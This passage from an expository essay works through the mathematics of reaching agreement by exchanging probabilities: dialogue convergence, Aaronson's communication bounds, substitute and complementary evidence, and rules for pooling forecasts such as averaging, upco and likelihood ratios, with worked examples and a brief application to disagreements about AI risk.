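If Ann speaks first, she says 1/3. She would have said 1/2 in row 2, so Bob learns the row. He already knows the column, so he announces 1, and Ann agrees. If Bob speaks first, he says 1/2. He would have said the same in column 2 but 1/4 in column 3, so Ann can rule out only column 3. She then says 1/2, as she would in either row, so Bob learns nothing new and the dialogue stops. With the same evidence, they reach certainty if Ann speaks first but only 50% if Bob does, so the consensus they reach by dialogue can fall short of the posterior they would reach by pooling their evidence.

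### Conversations that look irrational

Apparent stalemates like the one in the nine-state example can be arbitrarily long. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that for any $n$, there is a prior and a pair of partitions for which two people repeat the same conflicting posteriors for $n-1$ rounds and agree in round $n$. Each repetition rules out states in which the speaker would have announced a different posterior by then.

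People can also appear to agree long before the dialogue is over. In their 2023 paper, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct an exchange with the announcements 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4. Ann again knows the row and Bob the column. The table gives the number of equally likely states in each cell, with the paper's weights multiplied by 12 to get whole numbers. The actual state is one of the nine at the top left where the proposition is true.

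| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 9 true, 3 false | – | 24 false | – | – |
| **Row 2** | – | 3 true | 9 false | – | – |
| **Row 3** | 24 false | 8 true | – | – | – |
| **Row 4** | – | – | 12 true | – | 36 false |
| **Row 5** | – | 33 false | 3 false | 12 true | – |

The claim is true in exactly a quarter of the states in every row, so Bob learns nothing from Ann's first "1/4". Bob's "1/4" rules out column 4, where he would have said 1, and column 5, where he would have said 0. In the remaining columns, the claim is true throughout row 4 and false throughout row 5, so Ann's second "1/4" rules out both rows. The claim is then true throughout what remains of column 2 and false throughout what remains of column 3, so Bob's second "1/4" rules out both columns. Ann is left with the top-left cell, where the claim is true in 9 of 12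 states, and she announces 3/4. This rules out row 3, and Bob agrees.

The two people's posteriors were equal from the start but weren't yet common knowledge. Someone listening would have thought the matter settled after the second announcement, and couldn't have explained why both people later tripled their estimates. The dialogue is over only when neither person's next announcement would differ between the states not yet ruled out, and nobody can tell that from the numbers alone.

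With different weights in the same kind of grid, the announcements are 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4. Ann never changes her probability, and Bob appears to give in for no reason after hearing the same number a third time. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call this a *didactic* dialogue, because Ann is an expert whose opinion wouldn't change even if she knew everything Bob knows. They compare it to the dialogues of Plato in which Socrates knows the answer and his partner at first moves further away from it.

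These are instances of a general theorem about two speakers who take turns announcing probabilities. If the sequence of announcements is finite, and whenever one speaker announces 0 or 1 the other immediately says the same, then there is a common prior and a pair of partitions for which two perfect Bayesians would announce exactly those numbers and then agree on the last one.

The proof builds the dialogue backwards, starting with the top-left cell of the grid above, where both people would say 3/4. To put one more announcement in front of an existing dialogue, we add two groups of states to each of the speaker's cells, one where the claim is true and one where it is false. We choose their probabilities so that the speaker would announce the desired number in every cell, and the announcement therefore reveals nothing. The listener gets two new cells, one with all the added states where the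 claim is true and one with all those where it is false. The listener would reply 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Any other reply makes it common knowledge that the actual state isn't one of the added ones, and the old dialogue then continues as before. In the grid, columns 4 and 5 are the last states added, and rows 4 and 5 are the ones added before those.

Certainty is the exception. In this model, a person whose posterior is 1 knows the claim is true, and nobody can know a falsehood, so a listener who trusts the speaker has to accept the claim at once. An announcement short of certainty puts no limit on what the speaker can announce later. Someone could say 99.9999%, then 0.0001% at their next turn, and still be reasoning perfectly.

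Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis suggest that their theorem offers "some hope for our current troubled and polarized discourse", though it seems to offer little. The theorem shows that a transcript of probabilities can never prove two people irrational, as long as neither claims certainty. But the prior and the partitions are chosen after seeing the transcript, so the theorem would fit a conversation between two stubborn, irrational people equally well. Someone who knew what each speaker could have observed would be much better able to judge whether they were rational.

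The strange dialogues also depend on exact ties between posteriors. In the grid above, Ann would announce the same number in all five rows. If the probabilities were picked at random, no two of her cells would give the same posterior, so her first announcement would tell Bob which cell she was in. The 1982 paper therefore finds that, with probability 1, the process ends in one step. Real people create ties whenever they round, since "about 10%" could come from many different sets of evidence.

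### How many announcements does it take?

A dialogue that is guaranteed to end could still take longer than a lifetime. If Ann's private information consists of $n$ yes-or-no facts, her partition could have $2^n$ cells, and a limit based on the number of cells would be astronomical for even a hundred facts. Aaronson, a computer scientist, first conjectured that honest and rational people could go on disagreeing because reaching agreement would take too long, but he found that the number of announcements needn't depend on $n$.

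His result concerns approximate agreement. Ann and Bob *$(\varepsilon,\delta)$-agree* if the probability that their posteriors differ by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $\delta$. Aaronson proved that the dialogue described above brings them to this point after at most

$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

announcements, however much each of them privately knows. Some values are:

| Posteriors within | With probability at least | Announcements needed, at most |
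|---|---|---|
| 25 percentage points | 75% | 64 |
| 10 percentage points | 90% | 1,000 |
| 5 percentage points | 95% | 8,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 99% | 1,000,000 |

Aaronson writes that the world would be a remarkably different place if any two people could meet the first of these standards on sea-level rise after an hour's conversation. Sixty-four announcements in that hour would be about one a minute.

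The proof tracks the average of the square of a person's posterior, taken over all states and weighted by the prior. Suppose Ann announces $a$ and Bob revises his posterior to $b$. Across all the states in which Ann would have announced that number, Bob's revised posteriors average out to exactly $a$, because both numbers are averages of the same claim over the same states. (This fact is due to the economist Robin Hanson, who used it to argue that rational people can't foresee the direction of their disagreements.) So the differences between $b$ and $a$ cancel out on average, and the squares add up as in Pythagoras's theorem:

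$$\text{average of } b^2=\text{average of } a^2+\text{average of } (b-a)^2$$

If Ann and Bob still differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability above $\delta$, the last term is greater than $\delta\varepsilon^2$, so each announcement raises the average square by more than that amount. A posterior is never greater than 1, so its average square can't be either, and there must be fewer than $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ such increases.

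In the nine-state example, for instance, the average square of Ann's posterior is 2/27 at the start. Bob's is 3/27 after he hears her first announcement, and Ann's rises to 4/27 after she hears his. When Bob hears her second announcement, his average square also rises to 4/27, and it stays there because they now agree in every state.

The limit is even lower for an improbable claim. The average square starts no lower than the square of the prior, and it can't rise above the prior itself. If the prior is 10%, the average square can rise by at most 0.09 rather than 1, so the 1,000 announcements in the table become 90. But a gap of 10 percentage points is large when the prior is 10%.

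People don't need to state their probabilities to reach agreement. Aaronson imagines an outsider, Charlie, who shares the prior and hears every message but has no private information. Ann and Bob can both work out Charlie's current probability. Each then says only whether their own probability is noticeably higher than Charlie's, noticeably lower or about the same, which takes two bits. The number of messages still grows only as $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$, with a proven upper limit of $3{,}072/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$. Aaronson did not try to reduce the constant.

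He also extends the result to groups in which people talk only to their neighbours, provided everyone can reach everyone else, directly or through others. The number of messages then grows in proportion to the size of the group and to the square of the length of the longest chain of contacts needed to link two members.

The limit is so low partly because Ann and Bob only have to agree with each other. To estimate an arbitrary function of their combined knowledge, they would generally need to exchange a number of bits proportional to $n$.

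The probability of agreeing within this limit is calculated from the shared prior, so the result means that Ann and Bob should both expect to agree by then. If the true state is one they both considered extremely unlikely, the conversation might take much longer, and Aaronson doubts that anything can be proved about such cases. Agreement may also be temporary. In the dialogue that began with four announcements of 1/4, Bob's second "1/4" raised Ann's posterior to 3/4 but left his own at 1/4, so they were 50 percentage points apart just before she announced her new posterior.

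Two people can sometimes agree much faster by sharing noisy evidence than by announcing posteriors. Aaronson constructs a case in which Ann and Bob each hold a long string of coin tosses, and the number they want to estimate depends on how each of her tosses matches the neighbouring ones of his. Ann's first announcement reveals her first toss. Bob can combine it with his own first toss to foresee something that Ann can't, which creates a new difference between their estimates as the old one disappears. His reply reveals his first toss, which Ann can use in the same way. The two stay about equally far apart until they have gone through nearly all the tosses, so agreeing within $\varepsilon$ takes almost $1/\varepsilon^2$ announcements. They could have finished in two messages if each had sent a short list of their tosses, deliberately garbling the later ones more than the earlier ones. About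 24 tosses each would be enough to agree within $\varepsilon$ with 90% probability, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

### How much calculation does it take?

The number of messages doesn't measure how much computation each one requires. To interpret a single number from Ann, Bob has to calculate what she would have said in every state he thinks possible. Later in the dialogue, he also has to work out what she would have concluded from his earlier announcements in each of those states. With 10,000 yes-or-no facts there are $2^{10000}$ states, too many for anyone to go through.

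Aaronson therefore asks whether people with limited computing power could imitate such a dialogue so closely that even an all-powerful referee, who knew the true state and read the transcript, could hardly tell the difference. He assumes that they can calculate the disputed quantity from a full description of a state, and that they can pick states at random from those that Ann, or Bob, would consider possible. Bob can then estimate what Ann believes by sampling situations she might be in, then for each of these sampling situations she might think he is in, and so on, with one level for each message.

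If Ann's posterior is very close to the boundary between two messages, a tiny error in her estimate would make her send the wrong one. Aaronson solves this problem by having both people add a little random noise to their numbers, even when they could calculate them perfectly. The noise at most doubles the limit on the number of messages.

The amount of calculation again doesn't depend on $n$, but it grows exponentially in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$ and is enormous even for very modest aims. Suppose Ann and Bob would be satisfied to come within 50 percentage points of each other half the time. They need at most 16 noisy messages, but Aaronson's procedure would have them draw samples and evaluate states more than $2^{36864}$ times, a number with over 11,000 digits.

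He expects that others could greatly improve the procedure. It takes so much work because he doesn't assume that people can directly imagine situations that fit what they have already heard. Instead, they have to generate a vast number of situations and throw away nearly all of them. People who have just had a conversation can probably do better.

Aaronson concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement, and that the explanation for lasting disagreement must lie elsewhere, above all in the assumption of a common prior. This is convincing for communication, since a few dozen or a few hundred announcements would be enough for rough agreement. It is less convincing for calculation, because a procedure that takes $2^{36864}$ steps is impractical even if the number of steps doesn't grow with $n$. Until someone finds a practical procedure, people who exchange probabilities may fail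 to agree because it is too hard to work out what to infer from another person's number.

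## Does agreement mean that the evidence has been pooled?

Even if two people could do all that calculation and reached agreement, they might leave most of their evidence unused. Suppose that Ann and Bob each roll a fair die and hide the result from the other. They each consider the claim that both rolled the same number. Whatever Ann rolled, there is a 1/6 chance that Bob's die matches it, so her posterior is 1/6. Bob's is 1/6 for the same reason. Both of them know all this before either speaks, so their posteriors are already equal and common knowledge.

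Ann and Bob would each announce "1/6" in all 36 possible states, so their announcements remove no states from the public list, and the dialogue consensus is 1/6. But if Ann said that she had rolled a 4, Bob would know whether the claim was true. The pooled posterior is therefore either 0 or 1, and they cannot reach it by exchanging probabilities.

Exchanging likelihood ratios wouldn't help either. Ann is just as likely to roll a 4 if the rolls match as if they don't, so her evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so does Bob's. Whether the rolls match depends on both of them, so neither roll by itself is evidence for or against the claim.

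The same thing can happen in a group of any size. *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2013) gives what is essentially the following example. Everyone privately tosses a fair coin, and the claim is that the total number of heads is odd. Everyone's posterior is 1/2. In a group of a million, 999,999 people could tell each other their results and still be at 1/2, because the last toss could make the total odd or even.

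### Are such cases rare?

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis recognised in 1982 that a dialogue consensus can differ from the pooled posterior, but they argued that such cases are rare. With probability 1, each of Ann's cells gives a different posterior, so her first announcement reveals her cell, and the one-step dialogue ends at the pooled posterior.

For example, suppose Ann and Bob each roll a slightly unfair die with the probabilities below, which they both know. If Ann rolls a 6, her posterior is 17.0%, the chance that Bob also rolled a 6.

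| Ann's roll | Her posterior | Her posterior in whole percents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 16% |
| 2 | 16.5% | 17% |
| 3 | 16.6% | 17% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 17% |
| 5 | 16.8% | 17% |
| 6 | 17.0% | 17% |

Before rolling, both people give the claim a probability of about 16.67%, almost exactly as with fair dice. But each roll now leads to a different posterior. If Ann says "17.0%", Bob knows that she rolled a 6, and this one announcement is enough for him to answer with the pooled posterior, which is 0 or 100%.

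It was enough only because she gave her probability to a tenth of a percent. If she rounds to whole percents, she says "16%" after rolling a 1 and "17%" after rolling anything else. Suppose neither of them rolled a 1. When Ann says "17%", Bob can rule out only one of her six possible rolls, and his posterior rises to about 20%, whichever number he rolled. When he says "20%", Ann learns that he didn't roll a 1 either, so she also moves to about 20% and the dialogue stops. With rounding, they reach the pooled posterior only if at least one of them rolled a 1, which happens about 30% of the time.

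The 1982 result is correct, but "with probability 1" makes it sound more reassuring than it is. A prior picked at random will almost never produce exact ties, but it can easily produce posteriors too close together for people to distinguish, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has no chance of being exactly 1/2 but a reasonable chance of rounding to 1/2. The fairer the dice, the more digits Ann needs. If the probabilities of the faces differed by a millionth of a percent, she would have to state her percentage to six decimal places, and Bob would need to know the probabilities of her die just as precisely to infer the right roll. The extra digits would then only encode the roll, which Ann could more simply tell him.

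People don't pick their priors at random, either. Someone who has no reason to think one possibility likelier than another usually treats them as equally likely, which produces the ties that are excluded from the result as rare.

Ties can also hide whether two people's evidence overlaps. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and there are two independent reports on it. Each report has an 80% chance of supporting the claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so a supportive report has a likelihood ratio of 4. Ann and Bob each read one report, chosen at random, and both find that it supports the claim, which puts each of them at 80%. When Ann says "80%", Bob learns that her report was supportive, but not whether it was the one he read. He allows for both possibilities and moves to odds of 6:1, or about 86%. Ann then does the same, and the dialogue stops.

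If they had named their reports, they would have either stayed at 80% because they had read the same one, or moved to odds of 16:1, about 94%, because they had read different ones. The 86% they agreed on in the dialogue is wrong in both cases. This is the problem of overlapping evidence that Salamon and Rayhawk warned about, and even perfect Bayesians don't avoid it by exchanging posteriors. Exchanging likelihood ratios wouldn't solve it either. Both people would say "4" whether or not they had read the same report, so they have to say what they read.

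### When agreement does pool the evidence

People have good reason to want agreement without full disclosure, because full disclosure can take too long. In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) imagine an expert on economic history and an expert on monetary policy who want to forecast unemployment. Telling each other everything they had ever learned would take years. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner ask what the experts' evidence would have to be like for agreement to bring them close to the pooled posterior without that exchange.

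The answer depends on how the two people's evidence is related. Two pieces of evidence are *substitutes* if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, like two newspaper reports of the same event. They are *complements* if having one makes the other worth more, like the two dice rolls.

To make this precise, bring back Charlie, Aaronson's outsider with no private information. Write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the current posteriors of Ann, Bob and Charlie, and $p$ for the pooled posterior. The evidence consists of substitutes if

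$$\text{average of }(p-b)^2\;\le\;\text{average of }(a-c)^2$$

The left side measures how far Bob's probability would move if he learned everything Ann has observed. The right side measures how far Charlie's would move if he learned the same thing. So Ann's evidence must move Bob's probability, which already reflects evidence of his own, no further than it moves Charlie's, which reflects none. Frongillo and colleagues require this to hold however one narrows down what Ann and Bob might each have observed, which covers every point that any conversation could reach. They call the condition *rectangle substitutes*, because each such narrowing picks out a rectangle in a grid with Ann's observations as rows and Bob's as columns.

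The fair dice fail this test. Ann's roll wouldn't move Charlie from 1/6, so the right side is 0. But it would move Bob from 1/6 to either 0 or 1, so the left side is 5/36.

If the condition holds, complete agreement pools the evidence. When a posterior dialogue stops, Ann's and Bob's posteriors both equal Charlie's in every state still on the public list, so $a-c$ is zero and so is the right side. The left side must then be zero too, which means that Bob's posterior equals the pooled posterior. The same argument with the names exchanged applies to Ann.

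It isn't enough for the condition to hold at the start of the conversation. In a counterexample from the same paper, Ann and Bob both see the result of a fair coin toss, and each also sees a private bit, 0 or 1. Their bits match 90% of the time if the coin landed heads and differ 90% of the time if it landed tails. Asked for the probability that the bits differ, both say 10% after heads and 90% after tails, so they always agree. But the pooled posterior is 0 or 1, since comparing the two bits would settle the question.

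At the start, Charlie is at 50%, and Ann's evidence would move him by 40 percentage points, mostly because it includes the coin. The right side of the inequality is therefore 0.16. The left side is only 0.09, because Bob has already seen the coin, so the condition holds. Once Ann announces her posterior, Charlie also knows how the coin landed. The rest of her evidence would not move him, but it would still move Bob as much as before, so the right side falls to 0 while the left side stays at 0.09. Two people who have seen much of the same evidence can therefore agree because of the evidence they share, and never find out that their remaining evidence would settle the matter.

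Real conversations end in approximate agreement at best, so the theorem in the paper covers that case. Suppose that the typical gap between Ann's and Bob's posteriors is $g$, where "typical" means the square root of the average square. If their evidence satisfies the condition, the typical distance of each posterior from the pooled one is at most

$$\sqrt{10}\,\left(\frac{g}{2}\right)^{1/3}$$

This guarantee is weak. If the two people are typically within 1 percentage point of each other, it ensures only that they are within about 54 points of the pooled posterior. To ensure that they are within 10 points of the pooled posterior, the gap between them would have to be about 0.006 of a point.

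The paper also contains a much more practical result under the same condition. If Ann and Bob each round their initial posterior to the nearest whole percent, announce it once, and update on what they hear, both will typically end up within 1 point of the pooled posterior. If they round to the nearest 10%, they will typically be within 10 points. Rounding therefore causes little error when evidence consists of substitutes. With the unfair dice, by contrast, rounding away a few tenths of a percent left people at 20% when the answer was 0% or 100%.

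Substitutes also make early agreement more trustworthy than it was in the dialogue that jumped from 1/4 to 3/4. Two people who very nearly agree will stay fairly close, because they are already near the pooled posterior and further conversation can only bring them nearer to it on average.

### Independent evidence

Conditional independence, which Salamon and Rayhawk needed to multiply likelihood ratios, also ensures that agreement pools the evidence. Mossel and colleagues proved this for any number of people who start at 50% and whose observations are conditionally independent. If everyone's posterior becomes common knowledge, by whatever process, the shared posterior is the same one they would have reached by pooling all their observations.

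The proof measures the weight of each person's evidence by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is positive if the evidence supports the claim and negative if it counts against it. The sum of these weights determines the pooled posterior. When everyone has settled on a shared posterior $X$, Ann gives the claim probability $X$ whatever the weight of her own evidence. So the pooled posterior must average $X$ whether her evidence is strong or weak, which makes it uncorrelated with the weight of her evidence. The same is true for everyone else, so the pooled posterior is uncorrelated with the total weight. But the pooled posterior always rises when the total rises, so the two can be uncorrelated only if the total is the same in every state that remains possible. The pooled posterior must then be $X$.

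People in this model learn only how strongly all the evidence together bears on the claim, not what anyone else saw, but that is enough to get the probability right.

Conditionally independent pieces of evidence are not always substitutes by the squared measure above. In the earlier example, two people start at 10% and each looks for evidence that appears for 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Learning what Ann found would move Bob slightly more than it would move Charlie, with average squared changes of about 0.0082 and 0.0071. This evidence fails the test, but complete agreement still pools it, so passing the test is not necessary for pooling, though it is sufficient.

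Measuring evidence by how many bits of uncertainty it removes avoids the difficulty. Bob's evidence then already contains part of what Ann's would reveal about the claim, so hers is worth no more to him than to Charlie. Frongillo and colleagues extended their theorem to this and many other measures, and *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) independently reached a similar result. Squared differences, like limits in percentage points, can also make a strong disagreement about an improbable catastrophe look tiny.

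Mossel and colleagues also show how much it matters whether people announce probabilities or only conclusions. In their example, everyone in a population has an independent clue that is right two-thirds of the time, and 100 of these people form a "Senate". The senators tell each other their clues and then announce only which answer they think more likely. Everyone else adopts the Senate's answer, since it outweighs any single clue. The whole population now agrees, and this is common knowledge, but the answer uses none of the clues held outside the Senate. If the Senate had only five members, its answer would be wrong 21% of the time, however many people adopted it.

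Even when people exchange probabilities, the exact result requires full conditional independence. If the weights of people's evidence are merely uncorrelated given the truth, Mossel and colleagues prove only that a large group will probably favour the right answer. The chance of error falls at least in inverse proportion to the group's size, but this may be far slower than the evidence would allow, because some of it can remain unused.

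### Agreeing on a decision

People often want a good decision more than an accurate probability. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, August 2026) studies what agreement achieves in that case. In its model, Ann and Bob each observe something and repeatedly announce which action they now think is best. Charlie then acts, and all three receive the same reward. Because people can fall in and out of agreement, the paper focuses on *lasting agreement*, the point at which no further announcement could change anyone's recommendation.

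Lasting agreement can still lead to a much worse decision than pooling the evidence would. Suppose Ann and Bob each receive a random number from 0 to 99, and Charlie has to name the last two digits of their sum. All three earn a reward if he is right, and a very slightly larger one if he is right and the answer is 00. Whatever Ann's number is, she considers every answer equally likely, so the small bonus makes 00 the best choice. Bob reasons in the same way. They agree on 00 immediately, and exchanging opinions won't change their minds, but 00 is right only 1% of the time. If they had told Charlie their numbers, he would have been right every time.

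Bedaywi and colleagues also proved that agreement can't do arbitrarily badly if the problem is simple enough. Suppose that rewards are never negative, and that some exchange of $k$ bits would let Charlie earn an average reward of $\alpha$. Then two people in lasting agreement earn at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{2^{k/2}}$$

If 2 bits would be enough, agreement secures at least half of the achievable reward, but if 20 bits would be needed, it might secure only about a thousandth. The guarantee also weakens as the evidence is split among more people. Suppose Charlie could decide well if he knew only which of 16 categories the combined evidence fell into. Two people in lasting agreement would earn at least a quarter of what he could earn, but four people might earn only an eighth.

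Lasting agreement can also take a very long time, even when the problem is simple. In another of the paper's examples, Ann and Bob each receive a whole number from 1 to, say, 1,000. The two numbers are either equal or one apart, and Ann and Bob have to decide which. Suppose each equal pair is 1.5 times as likely as each unequal pair. Someone with a number from 2 to 999 knows that the other number could be the same, one lower or one higher. They put the chance that the numbers are equal at 43%, so they think the numbers are probably different. Someone with 1 or 1,000 can rule out one of the unequal cases and puts the chance at 60%.

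Suppose both have 400. In the first round both say "different", which rules out 1 and 1,000. The lowest possible number is now 2, and another round of "different" rules that out too. Ann and Bob agree on the wrong answer for 399 rounds before both say "equal". They would do no better by announcing probabilities, since both would say 43% each time. But they could have settled the question with two bits if each had said whether their number was odd or even.

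That shortcut works because Ann and Bob describe their evidence instead of giving their opinions. Bedaywi and colleagues generalize the idea with a method that sorts each person's possible observations into overlapping groups in advance. Each person then reports which groups their observation belongs to. If a short exchange could lead to a good decision, the method finds one that does nearly as well and whose length doesn't depend on the number of possible observations. It requires knowing the joint distribution of everything Ann and Bob might observe, so it doesn't directly apply to ordinary conversation. Still, it shows that a rough summary of the evidence can be far more useful than a precise statement of someone's conclusion.

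The paper also argues that assumptions that make agreement reliable, such as substitutes, already imply that a short exchange would be enough for a good decision. So agreement tends to be guaranteed reliable mainly when people could have summarised their evidence briefly anyway.

### Is evidence about a complex question made of substitutes or complements?

Real evidence rarely consists entirely of substitutes or entirely of complements. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a patient who takes several tests for a disease. One test may be more likely to give a false positive when another does, so the second positive result adds less than it seems to. Two other tests may detect different subtypes of the disease and complement each other. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* cites a result showing that even one bit of information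 can be partly a substitute and partly a complement.

Questions about AI catastrophe often involve several conditions that must all hold, like the five stages whose probabilities Bentham's Bulldog multiplied. Evidence about different stages tends to be complementary. Suppose that a catastrophe will happen if and only if two independent conditions hold, each with a probability of 50%. Ann knows whether the first holds, Bob knows whether the second does, and Charlie knows neither. Learning that Ann's condition holds would move Charlie from 25% to 50%, but it would move Bob from 50% to 100% if he knew that his own condition held.

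Complementary evidence of this kind needn't prevent pooling. Ann says "50%" if her condition holds and "0%" if it doesn't, so Bob learns what she knows from her number. Pooling can fail when someone's evidence doesn't change their probability, or changes it so little that rounding hides the change. Suppose one person knows which of two training methods a company will use, and another knows which method is dangerous. Each fact alone leaves the probability of disaster at 50%, but the two together determine whether disaster happens. As with the dice, neither person could tell from the other's posterior what the other knows, and both would truthfully report a likelihood ratio of 1.

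The theorems don't establish which kind of evidence is more common in disputes about AI risk, so any answer is a judgment. It seems most plausible that these disputes resemble the counterexample with the coin and the two bits. Forecasters read many of the same papers, test results and arguments, which are largely substitutes. Their private knowledge is often of specialised facts about how systems are trained, what a company plans or how a government would react, and the importance of these facts depends on what other people know. If that is right, two forecasters who agreed on 10% might have taken full account of the published evidence and still not know that their combined private knowledge supports a very different probability. They would be more likely to find out if they described what they know, including the parts that haven't changed their own minds.

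## When can a likelihood ratio be recovered from a probability?

A listener who knows a speaker's prior can recover the likelihood ratio of the speaker's evidence by rearranging the odds form of Bayes' rule:

$$\text{likelihood ratio}=\frac{\text{posterior odds}}{\text{prior odds}}$$

This tells the listener how strong the evidence was, though usually not what it was, since many different observations could have the same ratio.

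Now suppose that Ann and Bob share prior odds $O$ and that their evidence is conditionally independent. Their likelihood ratios $L_A$ and $L_B$ can then be multiplied. Write $o_A$ and $o_B$ for their posterior odds:

$$\text{pooled odds}=O\times L_A\times L_B=O\times\frac{o_A}{O}\times\frac{o_B}{O}=\frac{o_A\,o_B}{O}$$

Under these conditions, a posterior and a likelihood ratio contain the same information, and anyone who knows $O$ can convert one into the other.

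To recover Ann's likelihood ratio from her posterior, Bob needs to know her prior, which can't be 0 or 1, and to trust that she applied Bayes' rule correctly. Their evidence must be conditionally independent only if he multiplies her ratio by his own.

Ann and Bob don't need to have the same prior. The philosophers Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024) show in *Updating on the evidence of others* that Bob can divide out Ann's prior, whatever it was, and apply the resulting likelihood ratio to his own odds. The two only have to agree on how probable her evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Pettigrew and Weisberg think that people know each other's priors fairly often, because speakers describe how their views have shifted or because a field has a customary starting point. They use this result against the argument that there must be only one correct way to interpret evidence,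 since otherwise people couldn't rely on each other's conclusions. They reply that people only need to know which priors others are using.

### Jane and James's coin

The main example in *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs* meets all these conditions. Jane and James both think a coin has a 20% chance of being unfair, and they know that an unfair coin would land heads 75% of the time. Each tosses it five times in private. A head is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times as probable if the coin is unfair as if it is fair, and a tail is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 times as probable.

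| | Jane | James | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses | 5 heads | 4 heads, 1 tail | 9 heads, 1 tail |
| Likelihood ratio | $1.5^5\approx 7.6$ | $1.5^4\times 0.5\approx 2.5$ | $1.5^9\times 0.5\approx 19.2$ |
| Posterior odds (ratio × 1/4) | 1.90 | 0.63 | 4.8 |
| Posterior | 65% | 39% | 83% |

In the post, they tell each other their likelihood ratios, which are about 7.5 and 2.5. They multiply these to get about 19, then multiply that by their prior odds of 1:4 to get odds of about 5:1 that the coin is unfair.

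But they could have reached 83% from their posteriors. A probability of 65% is odds of 1.86, and 39% is odds of 0.64. Dividing each by the prior odds of 1/4 gives likelihood ratios of 7.4 and 2.6, which again multiply to about 19. Rounding the posteriors to whole percents barely changes the result here.

Salamon and Rayhawk set the conversation in a crowded tavern, where nobody has pen and paper. The calculation is easier with likelihood ratios, mostly because percentages are awkward to multiply. If Jane and James had announced their posterior odds, they would only have had to multiply 1.90 by 0.63 and then by 4. So the example supports sharing likelihood ratios only when the listener can't do the calculation or doesn't know the speaker's prior.

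Ratios have a further advantage in a second conversation. Suppose Jane and James have both reached 83%, and Jane then tosses the coin once more and gets heads. Her odds rise from 4.8 to 7.2, or 88%. To interpret the new figure, James has to divide 7.2 by 4.8, which gives the correct ratio of 1.5. If he divided by the original 1/4, he would get about 29 and count the first ten tosses again. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, warn about this double-counting and note that people can avoid it only if they remember what they have already learned from each other. If Jane instead reported a ratio of 1.5 for her latest toss, James wouldn't need to remember what either of them had believed before it.

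### Averaging and multiplying posteriors

People who hear two probabilities often average them. For Jane and James, the average is 52%, far below the correct 83%. Another rule, *upco* ("updating on the credences of others", meaning their probabilities), multiplies the announced odds. Here that gives odds of 1.86 × 0.64 ≈ 1.19, or a probability of about 54%.

Upco counts all the evidence but counts the prior twice. Each person's posterior odds include the prior odds of 1:4, so the product includes 1:16, as if Jane and James had started with a 6% prior that the coin was unfair. The error can be large even when nobody has any evidence. Two people who share a prior of 10% and have seen nothing would both say "10%", and upco would give them odds of 1:81, or about 1%.

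A third rule, *geometric pooling*, multiplies two people's odds and takes the square root. Pettigrew and Weisberg show in *Geometric Pooling* that when two people share a prior and pool their probabilities for a coin's possible biases this way, they get the same result as they would from half their combined data. For Jane and James, the rule counts the prior once but takes the square root of the combined likelihood ratio of their evidence, reducing it from 19 to about 4.4.

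| Rule | How it counts the prior | How it counts the evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | no fixed amount | no fixed amount | 52% |
| Geometric pooling | once | at half strength | 52% |
| Upco | twice | in full | 54% |
| Upco, then divide by the prior odds | once | in full | 83% |

A more basic problem with averaging is that the result always lies between the two probabilities. Someone who shares Jane and James's prior and trusts them both should move to 65% after hearing only Jane, to 39% after hearing only James, and to 83% after hearing both. Pettigrew and Weisberg cite a theorem by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera that people who would adopt either expert's probability if they heard only that one, but would average the two if they heard both, must be certain that the experts will never disagree.

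The proof is short. Let $q$ and $r$ be the experts' probabilities. Whenever the listener hears $q$ alone, they adopt it. So across the cases in which the first expert says $q$, the averages $(q+r)/2$ must themselves average out to $q$, which means that $r$ must average out to $q$ too. It follows that the average of $qr$ over all cases equals the average of $q^2$. The same argument with the experts exchanged shows that it equals the average of $r^2$. Therefore

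$$\text{average of }(q-r)^2=\text{average of }q^2-2\times\text{average of }qr+\text{average of }r^2=0$$

The experts can differ only in cases to which the listener gives a probability of zero.

### The case for upco

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, defend upco with an argument that doesn't mention priors or evidence. Suppose you are 40% confident that a candidate will win an election, and an equally competent and well-informed columnist puts the chance at 80%. Averaging gives 60%, while upco multiplies your odds of 2:3 by the columnist's odds of 4:1 and gives 73%.

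Your new probability for that candidate should also affect your related opinions, such as how likely another candidate from the same party is to win a different seat. Pettigrew and Weisberg assume that you don't change how likely you think the second candidate is to win if the first wins, or if the first loses. You then read a column about the second candidate and adjust your probabilities again. They argue that it shouldn't matter which column you read first.

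If you average, the order in which you read the columns matters. In their example, you start at 40% for the first candidate and 50% for the second, with a 30% chance that both win, and the second columnist gives the second candidate 60%. Averaging leaves you at 59% for the second candidate if you read the column about the first candidate first, and at 63% if you read it second. With upco, you end at 72% in either order.

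The reason is that averaging doesn't give a report any fixed strength as evidence. When the columnist says "80%", averaging takes a reader at 40% up to 60%, more than doubling their odds, but takes a reader at 90% down to 85%, cutting their odds by more than a third. Upco multiplies both readers' odds by 4, and multiplication gives the same result in any order.

Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that upco is the only rule for which the order never matters among those that meet four conditions:

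- When the other person is at 50%, a higher starting probability of your own gives a higher result.
- The result doesn't jump when one of the probabilities changes slightly.
- Two people at 50% stay at 50%.
- Exchanging the two people's probabilities makes no difference.

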